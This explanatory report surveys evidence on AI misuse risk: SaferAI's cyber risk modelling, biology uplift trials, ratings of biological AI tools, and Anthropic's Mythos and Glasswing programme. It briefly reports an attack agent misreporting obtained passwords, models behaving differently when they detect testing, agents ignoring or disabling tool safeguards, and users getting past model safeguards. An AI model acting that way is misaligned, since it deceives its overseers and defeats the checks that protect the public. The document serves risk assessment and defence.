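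### Nine scenarios and nine experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It graded attackers on RAND's five levels. The figures for a world without AI came from past incidents and published statistics, and one specialist reviewed each scenario. To check that such reviews work, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, and the reviewer objected to all three. This gives some reassurance that reviewers catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and three numbers.

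The indicators were two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Scores on them rise quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached at least 55 per cent. DeepMind's result of 11 out of 50 is therefore long out of date, because it came from a model of the earlier period.

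Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, in which a criminal group locks a small company's data and demands a ransom. SaferAI ran this as a Delphi study, in which the experts made estimates separately, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. Nine of the 43 people it approached took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to supply 50 estimates and give a lowest and highest plausible value for every one. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time, since AI could hardly improve it.

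For the other eight scenarios they used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given descriptions of five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random numbers from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together to get a spread of possible losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest rise was in phishing by amateurs, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Which of the four factors mattered most varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per actor.

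Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead such attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspect that some of the fall is an artefact of how the method averages estimates. For quantities, it adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Suppose, as an invented example, that a factor has the values 5, 10 and 100 without AI, which average about 24. A simulated expert then gives 8, 12 and 20 for attackers with AI, which average about 13. The most likely value has risen, but the average has nearly halved because the expert gave a narrower range. The two declines are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders strong attackers.

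SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts only on the one scenario that both had estimated. Their estimates of the chances of completing steps were within 6 per cent of each other on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, were as much as 70 per cent lower than the humans'. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because giving one model descriptions of five experts doesn't produce five independent opinions. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

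The human estimates are imperfect. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Still, if simulated experts tend to underestimate quantities, most of the nine results may be too low.

Murray and colleagues say their findings should be "not used directly for decision making without further validation", but they consider them useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. These comparisons require the errors to be of similar size in each scenario, which is doubtful because the simulated experts were much worse at estimating quantities than probabilities.

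### What researchers added in 2026

Several studies in 2026 tested or extended this approach. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tried simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known answers and called the results encouraging. However, predicting a benchmark score differs from predicting how many criminals will adopt a method, and SaferAI's simulated experts had the most trouble with the second kind of question.

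*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to compare the levels of danger at which AI companies promise to act. The result depends on which estimate of current damage is used. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), while the FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. If AI raised damage by 10 per cent, it would add $50 billion on the first figure and less than $2 billion on the second. Anterola and colleagues chose the first as the better guide to actual harm, but call their own values illustrative. They found too little evidence to support any number for biology.

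Another difficulty is that the factors affect each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and was co-written by several SaferAI researchers. It says that most current models treat the factors as independent, which is rarely justified. If half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90 per cent of the time, while the rest complete each step 10 per cent of the time, each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. The true figure is 41 per cent, because most attackers who get past the first step are skilled. SaferAI's experts are supposed to allow for this by assuming that the previous step has worked, but this is hard to do in one's head. SaferAI's method also ignores that more people will probably attempt an attack once it succeeds more often.

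In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's team agreed that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and reported that some experts saw little connection between a benchmark task and the step they had to estimate. A critic there thought it would be better to describe a model to experts in detail and ask them directly about the outcome. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to this. It asked experts what would happen if AI's ability to help create self-spreading malicious programs became widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Asking directly avoids multiplying many doubtful numbers, but defenders can't learn from the answer which step to make harder.

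### Automated tests and red-teaming

All these estimates depend on evidence about what models can do. Most of it comes from automated tests, in which a computer sets the tasks and marks the answers. These tests are cheap to run, cover many skills and put every model under the same conditions. But Zhang points out that they capture little of real misuse, in which a person tries something, sees it fail and asks again. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks indicate whether a model has an ability, but are much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

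A cyber range is a more realistic automated test, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues drew on one with 32 steps. A range can show that a model handles each step separately but loses track of the whole attack, which short tasks would not reveal. It still can't measure how often an attack would succeed against a real company.

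In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. They can change their approach when something fails, and they may notice a danger that nobody had written a test for. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. An expert's success doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask. It also doesn't show that the model made the difference, unless other experts attempt the same task without the model.

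### Controlled uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure how much better the group with AI does. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. The researchers fixed the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

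The trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks, but only nine people completed them, four with AI and five without. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low rate. Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person progressed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 points they tracked, a pattern that doesn't show up in a count of completed tasks. An assessor with an attack chain can use this detail to see which step AI helped with.

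Many trials are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such small studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, instead of testing statistically whether uplift occurred. These descriptions can reveal, for example, that participants misunderstood the model's advice. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether a participant who succeeded with AI would have succeeded anyway.

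AI's measured contribution can depend greatly on the task. AI helped beginners much more clearly with the biosecurity questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the trial that Zhang cites, than it did in the laboratory.

Murray and colleagues note that nobody can realistically run a trial to measure how much AI helps a leading state spy on a well-defended target. Trials are also slow, and a model may have several successors by the time the results come out. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and recommend shared libraries of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to write its own.

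People who work without AI are also becoming hard to find. *Cyborg evals* quotes the research group METR, which found in early 2026 that 30 to 50 per cent of the software developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The article proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. This comparison would be easier to run, but it would measure only the latest improvement. If three successive models each made attackers 1.3 times as successful, no single trial would look alarming, but attackers would end up about 2.2 times as successful as they were at the start.

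Comparisons with people working without AI may also become less relevant as AI agents improve. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 people worked with an AI assistant in a 24-hour security contest while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. Comparing the two groups can show whether the human still adds anything, which an ordinary uplift trial can't.

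### Can tests show that a model is safe?

A common objection is that these tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't prove that it lacks one. A model might fail only because the testers used poor tools, stopped too early or asked in the wrong way. DeepMind's test allowed 30 commands per challenge, and a patient attacker could use thousands. Someone with an open-weight model could also retrain it for the task.

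Tests can set a limit on the danger even if they can't rule it out. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate under those conditions is very probably below 3 per cent. But an adversary who can make many attempts may still succeed at a rate that low, and the limit holds only for the tools and methods that the testers tried.

Another reply is to use test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can argue that each known path to harm contains a step the model doesn't make easier, and support each part of the argument with tests, without having to show that the model is harmless in every respect. But the argument becomes weaker as it depends on more claims, because their probabilities multiply, as they do for the steps of an attack. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of ten independent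 claims, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases are not meant to cover every possible path, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in a way nobody had considered.

Other industries also manage without proof. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Murray and colleagues hope that AI developers will eventually work to limits of this kind. But nobody can yet list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, as engineers can for an aircraft.

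Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates at least let people find out when they are wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, its makers know they have to revise it. For now, the records are barely good enough for such a check. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and that databases seldom record whether the attacker used AI.

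## What paths to harm run from AI in biology and chemistry?

Biological and chemical attacks are rare, so there are no yearly loss figures to check forecasts against. The evidence on AI's contribution comes from experiments with volunteers, expert ratings of software and surveys of forecasters, and it covers two kinds of AI. General language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can explain techniques, help plan work and suggest why an experiment failed. Specialised tools learn from scientific data, such as genetic sequences or molecular structures, and predict how living things and chemicals behave or design new ones. Researchers use these tools to develop drugs and vaccines.

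Language models and specialised tools suggest different paths to harm. A language model may let someone with little training attempt work that used to require an expert, which increases the number of possible attackers. A specialised tool may increase the harm that the most capable attackers could do, by helping experts design something worse than they could without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) calls these effects lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the more immediate danger.

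Researchers know far more about beginners than about experts. They can recruit beginners by the hundred and check whether a standard procedure worked, but expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define in new research. Yet experts appear in the few public reports of worrying use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five such cases involving its Claude models, and the users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026).

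### From a design to a weapon

A 2022 experiment shows how far a dangerous design can be from a weapon. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina and colleagues used software that proposes new molecules for medicines and normally avoids any that look poisonous. They made it favour toxicity instead, and within six hours they had 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The change was trivial, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The figure of 40,000 became famous, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese-language article on AI and biological weapons, still quoted it in 2026.

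Urbina and colleagues did not publish the list of molecules, and they did not make or test any of them. To hurt anyone, an adversary would have had to find out which predictions were right and which molecules could be made. They would then have needed the ingredients, a laboratory, the skill to produce a poison without being poisoned, and a way to get it to the victims. Highly toxic chemicals were known long before 2022, so a shortage of designs was probably not the main obstacle for most would-be attackers. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, withholding the list avoided a data hazard, but the article was still an attention hazard, because readers learned from it that the method worked.

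The same gap exists in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a biological model that generated a substantially modified virus from scratch, the first time AI had designed anything on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so someone has to test them in a laboratory to find the few that do.

Physical work limits beginners and experts in different ways. A beginner with perfect instructions may still lack equipment, access to regulated materials and practice in handling them. An expert may have all three but still needs time to build and test each new design, so a tool that produces thousands of designs in an afternoon speeds up the whole project much less than it speeds up the design work. The Belfer Center thinks these physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening.

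Testers have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology, so most of the evidence below is about biology.

### Two experiments with beginners

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much language models help people with little biological training. Participants worked on problems on a computer in one study and worked in a laboratory in the other, and the results look contradictory.

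| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Eight sets of questions and computing problems | Five practical tasks, three of them "core" tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Result without AI | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% of people completed the core tasks |
| Result with AI | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% of people completed the core tasks |

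Researchers from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities carried out the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing problem each, with or without AI. The headline result is that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI.

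Beginners with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the beginners were better biologists. The results on written questions came from only ten people, and some participants had experience of testing language models, which most beginners lack. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported that, despite the models' safeguards, they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

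Hong and colleagues ran the eight-week laboratory trial for the nonprofit Active Site. Its practical tasks together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. Those with AI could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, so refusals do not explain the weak result.

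AI came closest to a clear benefit in the cell-growing task, which 69 per cent of people with AI completed, against 55 per cent without it. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a small benefit, but the data also allow for no benefit, or for more than a doubling of the chance of success.

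Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the results differ

Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models from around the middle of 2025. The starting points were also similar. Without AI, beginners got about 5 per cent of the questions right in one study, and about 7 per cent of beginners finished the core laboratory tasks in the other.

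Part of the explanation is that beginners in the computer study could do well just by passing on a model's answer, since models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In the laboratory, participants had to handle the equipment themselves. The laboratory comparison group also had videos of people doing similar work, which are probably a better substitute for AI for physical tasks than for hard virology questions.

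The scoring also matters because the computer study marked each answer separately, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial required success at three difficult tasks. If AI raised the chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40 to 45 per cent, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4 to 9.1 per cent, or about two more successes in a group of 77 people. A trial of this size could easily miss such a benefit.

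Many people took the trial as evidence that beginners lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, looking closely at a task in which people had to choose the right materials and method on paper before starting the practical work.

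Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. Their notebooks showed that only 33 went on to use the right ones, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41 per cent of the 29. The original analysis implied about half that success rate, and so made the practical work look harder, because it counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials when many had hedged by requesting several.

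Better advice could therefore have made a real difference. If all 60 had started the practical work with a correct plan and 41 per cent had finished, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with current models.

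### What the laboratory trial left out

In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. This trial may have understated it. About 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though photographs of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined adversary might also learn to use the models better, or use software that other people had built around them. But the trial may have overstated the effect because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment, obtain materials or hide what they were doing. It therefore provides little evidence about the stages at which someone without institutional support might get stuck first.

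Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but the original cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper automated tests that companies use in between. This would work only if a company can reverse a release, which it can't do with open-weight models.

The result changed some minds. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, forecasting 30 per cent without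 AI and 40 per cent with it.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the trial's result. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate was 0.7 per cent. Their estimate of the risk rose less than fivefold even though beginners in the imagined trial were five times as likely to succeed with AI, so they evidently thought that beginners' laboratory skill mattered but that much of the danger lay elsewhere.

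### The sceptics and the whole chain

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, raised doubts about this field before the 2026 experiments. It called the research on language models and biological tools young and often speculative, and concluded that the models and tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to start from a sound account of how AI could lead to biological harm and then test it rigorously. On this view, evidence that a model answers questions well, or that a tool produces good designs, covers one step toward harm and doesn't show whether anyone could complete the others.

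The sceptics had good grounds at the time, because most uplift experiments had found little or no effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, however, that these experiments were small and their participants may not have been representative. The laboratory trial later supported the sceptics on an important point, since models that did very well on biology tests were much less useful to a beginner in the laboratory.

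Other evidence now points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a more recent study in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. By 2025, a leading model was also outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on written laboratory problems. RAND states its position in the title of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025).

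Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, dispute how much protection the physical stages give. They argue, from their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The laboratory trial gives this argument some support, because five of the 76 beginners without AI completed all the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher. If one untrained person in fifteen can do this when given a laboratory, the skill barrier stops most people but not everyone, and access to a laboratory and materials may matter more.

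Demanding evidence on the whole chain is also impractical, because nobody can lawfully or safely test whether AI helps people make a real weapon. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes, and some of the relevant data is classified. Companies that waited for complete evidence would not have it until an attack happened. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to models without proof that the models were dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that they were, and Google DeepMind because a model had triggered an early warning in its tests.

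What a finding means still depends on the whole chain. A high score on virology questions is weak evidence about beginners, but it may matter more for a trained biologist, who can already do the practical work and might mainly lack a good answer to one hard question. The trial didn't test trained biologists, so its small effect shouldn't reassure anyone about them.

### Rating the specialised tools

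Specialised tools are harder to keep track of than language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that a handful of companies make the leading language models, whereas many research groups in different countries make biological tools. It is also unclear whether computing power is a good guide to how dangerous a biological tool is, so rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of computing could miss dangerous tools.

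The most systematic attempt to rate these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the assessors defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment planning. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art ones, most of which had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

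The assessors then judged each of the 57 tools on three criteria: capability (whether it can do things useful for misuse), maturity (how developed it is) and availability (how easily people can get it). They combined these judgements into one rating. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
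| Amber | 15 | 26% | Needs assessment case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Eight of the 13 red tools, or 61.5 per cent, were fully open source. Availability is one of the criteria for a red rating, so red tools would tend to be more open than others even if openness were unrelated to capability. Still, some of the most worrying tools are already public and cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent.

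Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name the 57 tools. A list of red tools would be an attention hazard, since an adversary would no longer have to search for them. But without the names, outside researchers can't check the ratings, and a university deciding whether to host a tool can't look it up.

A rating of the tool alone also leaves out the adversary. In February 2026 RAND published a separate scoring tool for biological design software. According to Think Tank Weekly's summary, assessors score both how severe a biological change the software could help cause and how capable a person would have to be to use it. A combined score would hide the difference between software that could contribute to a severe change but is useful only to a few well-equipped laboratories and software with milder effects that any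 biology student could use.

Any fixed list goes out of date quickly, so RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings current. It plans to have software search the web for new tools and a language model read their technical descriptions to pick out those that experts should examine. The public would see summaries, and trusted government users would see the detailed assessments. The observatory will also include a calculator where developers can enter their model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, and get back a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards.

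The calculator would reach small academic groups that have no safety staff and may never have considered misuse. It could also show them, before release, how much the risk depends on whether they choose open or restricted access. But the result will depend on what developers enter, and a group that hasn't thought about misuse may not recognise a dangerous capability in its own tool. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

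### Agents that operate the tools

Until recently, specialised tools were so hard to use that they mostly helped specialists. Users had to choose the right tool, format the data, type commands, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. AI agents can increasingly do this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests show that agents can already choose and operate biological tools at a basic level.

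Agents therefore connect the two paths to harm. A beginner could ask an agent in ordinary language for something only a specialised tool can produce. An expert could have an agent run several tools in sequence, checking and improving the designs. The Frontier Model Forum adds that beginners might use agents to build small tools for a narrow purpose.

Agents may also weaken some existing protections. Some developers restrict who can use a tool, or leave sensitive data out of its training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent might rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a user restore an ability the developer deliberately left out. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool will not be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. This affects what a paper should contain, because a detailed description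 of a withheld tool becomes more useful to an adversary as agents get better at turning descriptions into working software.

Agents' effect on physical work is less certain. Automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could let an agent order work that its user couldn't do by hand. A beginner would then need less practical skill, but the laboratories can check orders and refuse them, as companies that make DNA to order can.

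The Frontier Model Forum based its warnings largely on conversations with experts and calls them preliminary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much easier chat interfaces make these tools to use, or on whether beginners or experts gain more from them. Based on an exercise about a fictional pandemic, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concluded more firmly that rapid advances in AI and biology are eroding the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the maximum possible harm. The exercise shows what specialists find plausible, but it doesn't measure either effect. A tool can also become more dangerous without improving. If it is rated low-risk because only a specialist can operate it, the rating will be wrong once an AI agent can operate it for anyone who asks.

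## What paths run from AI research in computer security and cryptography?

Unlike a dangerous biological design, a program that breaks into computers can do harm without first going through a laboratory. Attackers can copy it for free and reach many of their targets over the internet in seconds, even from another country. They also lose little when an attempt fails. If a program works on one computer in a thousand, an attacker who tries it on a million still gets into a thousand.

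As part of their ordinary work, security researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an attacker could take advantage of. To show that a mistake is serious, they often write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Defenders need both skills to decide what to fix first, so an AI model that is good at this work helps both attackers and defenders.

### What still limits attackers

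Getting into one computer rarely gains an attacker much by itself, because they still have to reach something valuable, avoid notice and turn the access into money or secrets. A company can make these steps harder by watching its network for odd behaviour, keeping important systems apart from the rest and storing backups where an intruder can't reach them.

Easy copying also helps defenders. Once a software maker knows about a vulnerability, it can often change a few lines of code and send the corrected version, or patch, to every customer at once, which may take only days or weeks. Nobody can protect the human population against a new virus that quickly.

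A patch protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can compare the new version with the old one to look for the flaw it fixes. Suppose a million computers run a faulty program and 90 per cent of them get the patch within a month. The other 100,000 are then in more danger than before, because the patch has made the flaw easier to find. Hospital equipment and factory machinery may go unpatched for years. AI can help software makers write patches faster and help attackers work out faster what those patches fixed.

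### AI in real attacks

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI-assisted attacks as a largely hypothetical danger. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the 2026 edition instead discussed real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. Several cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 show who benefited from AI and at which steps.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. The agent helped to study the targets, get into their networks, pick out the most damaging files and write the demands. AI mainly supplied labour, since an operation of that size would normally need several people. Anthropic also described a person who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built it without AI.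 In that case AI supplied the skill to build the software, and buyers could use it without having that skill themselves.

The third case involved a far stronger adversary. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. Few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

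The AI may have done a large share of the work but a much smaller share of the difficult part, and a beginner with the same agent might not have known which results to distrust. Anthropic also sees only its own customers and reports only the ones it catches, so this evidence leaves out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. In these cases, AI had taken over much of the routine work of studying targets, breaking in and sorting stolen data, but we can't tell from them how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

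### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general release. The company wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

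*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the model wrote exploits without human direction and combined several vulnerabilities into one attack. Combining them matters because modern software has layers of protection. A vulnerability that gets an attacker past only one layer may look too minor to fix, but it becomes serious if a model can find the others needed to get past the rest.

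These vulnerabilities were already in everyday software, and anyone with access to the model could have searched for them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and several security companies. These organisations produce much of the world's software, so a patch from one of them can protect a very large number of people. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access. Willison, who is not involved in the programme, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

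Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic was also adding about 150 organisations. Somebody has to confirm each vulnerability, then write and test a patch, and the total doesn't show how many the partners had fixed.

### Was the alarm justified?

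Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on a range of security benchmarks, and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Others argued that small open models could do much the same with the right setup.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, assessing the discovery of vulnerabilities separately from their exploitation. It found a large and real jump in exploitation, which put Mythos Preview well past GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It could not tell how much the model had improved on earlier ones at discovery, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for vulnerabilities.

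Suppose a company used to spend $50,000 a year looking for vulnerabilities and found five. It then spends $1 million a year with a new model and finds 100. That is twenty times as many, but each discovery still costs $10,000, so the extra money could explain the whole increase. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the money would require searching the same software with the old and new models on equal budgets.

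The jump in exploitation would matter even if discovery had not improved. Many known vulnerabilities never lead to an attack because writing a reliable exploit takes an expert too long. If a model can do this work cheaply, an old, unpatched vulnerability can become worth attacking. This also favours giving defenders early access, though a lead of seven months implies that models on the ordinary trend would have reached the same capability by about November 2026. The restriction could therefore give defenders several months at most.

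*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn writes that the model could attack vulnerable networks in several stages, much faster than a person could. But the testers could not determine whether it could do the same to well-defended systems. The results are already alarming for a small business with old software and no security staff, while a bank that watches its network constantly has more reason to wait for evidence about well-defended systems.

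### General release with safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so customers could use the stronger one for most purposes while Anthropic tried to keep it from helping with attacks.

A company checking its own program and a criminal checking someone else's may ask the same question, so a filter that checks only the question will either help the criminal or hinder the company. In October Anthropic expanded a scheme that checks who the user is. Qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, which block fewer requests, and the Glasswing partners moved into a level for specialised work. Like the consent check in voice cloning, this check works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

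### When the mathematics is the problem

In the second half of 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying encryption. Unlike the mistakes that patches fix, these weaknesses did not come from programming errors.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public-key encryption, each user has a key that anyone may see and a matching key that stays secret, which lets a shopper send a card number to a website without first meeting its owner. This depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the main systems, that calculation is multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than starting from 3,233 and finding the two numbers. A typical RSA key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and the best published methods for ordinary computers would take impossibly long to find the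 two numbers that were multiplied to make it.

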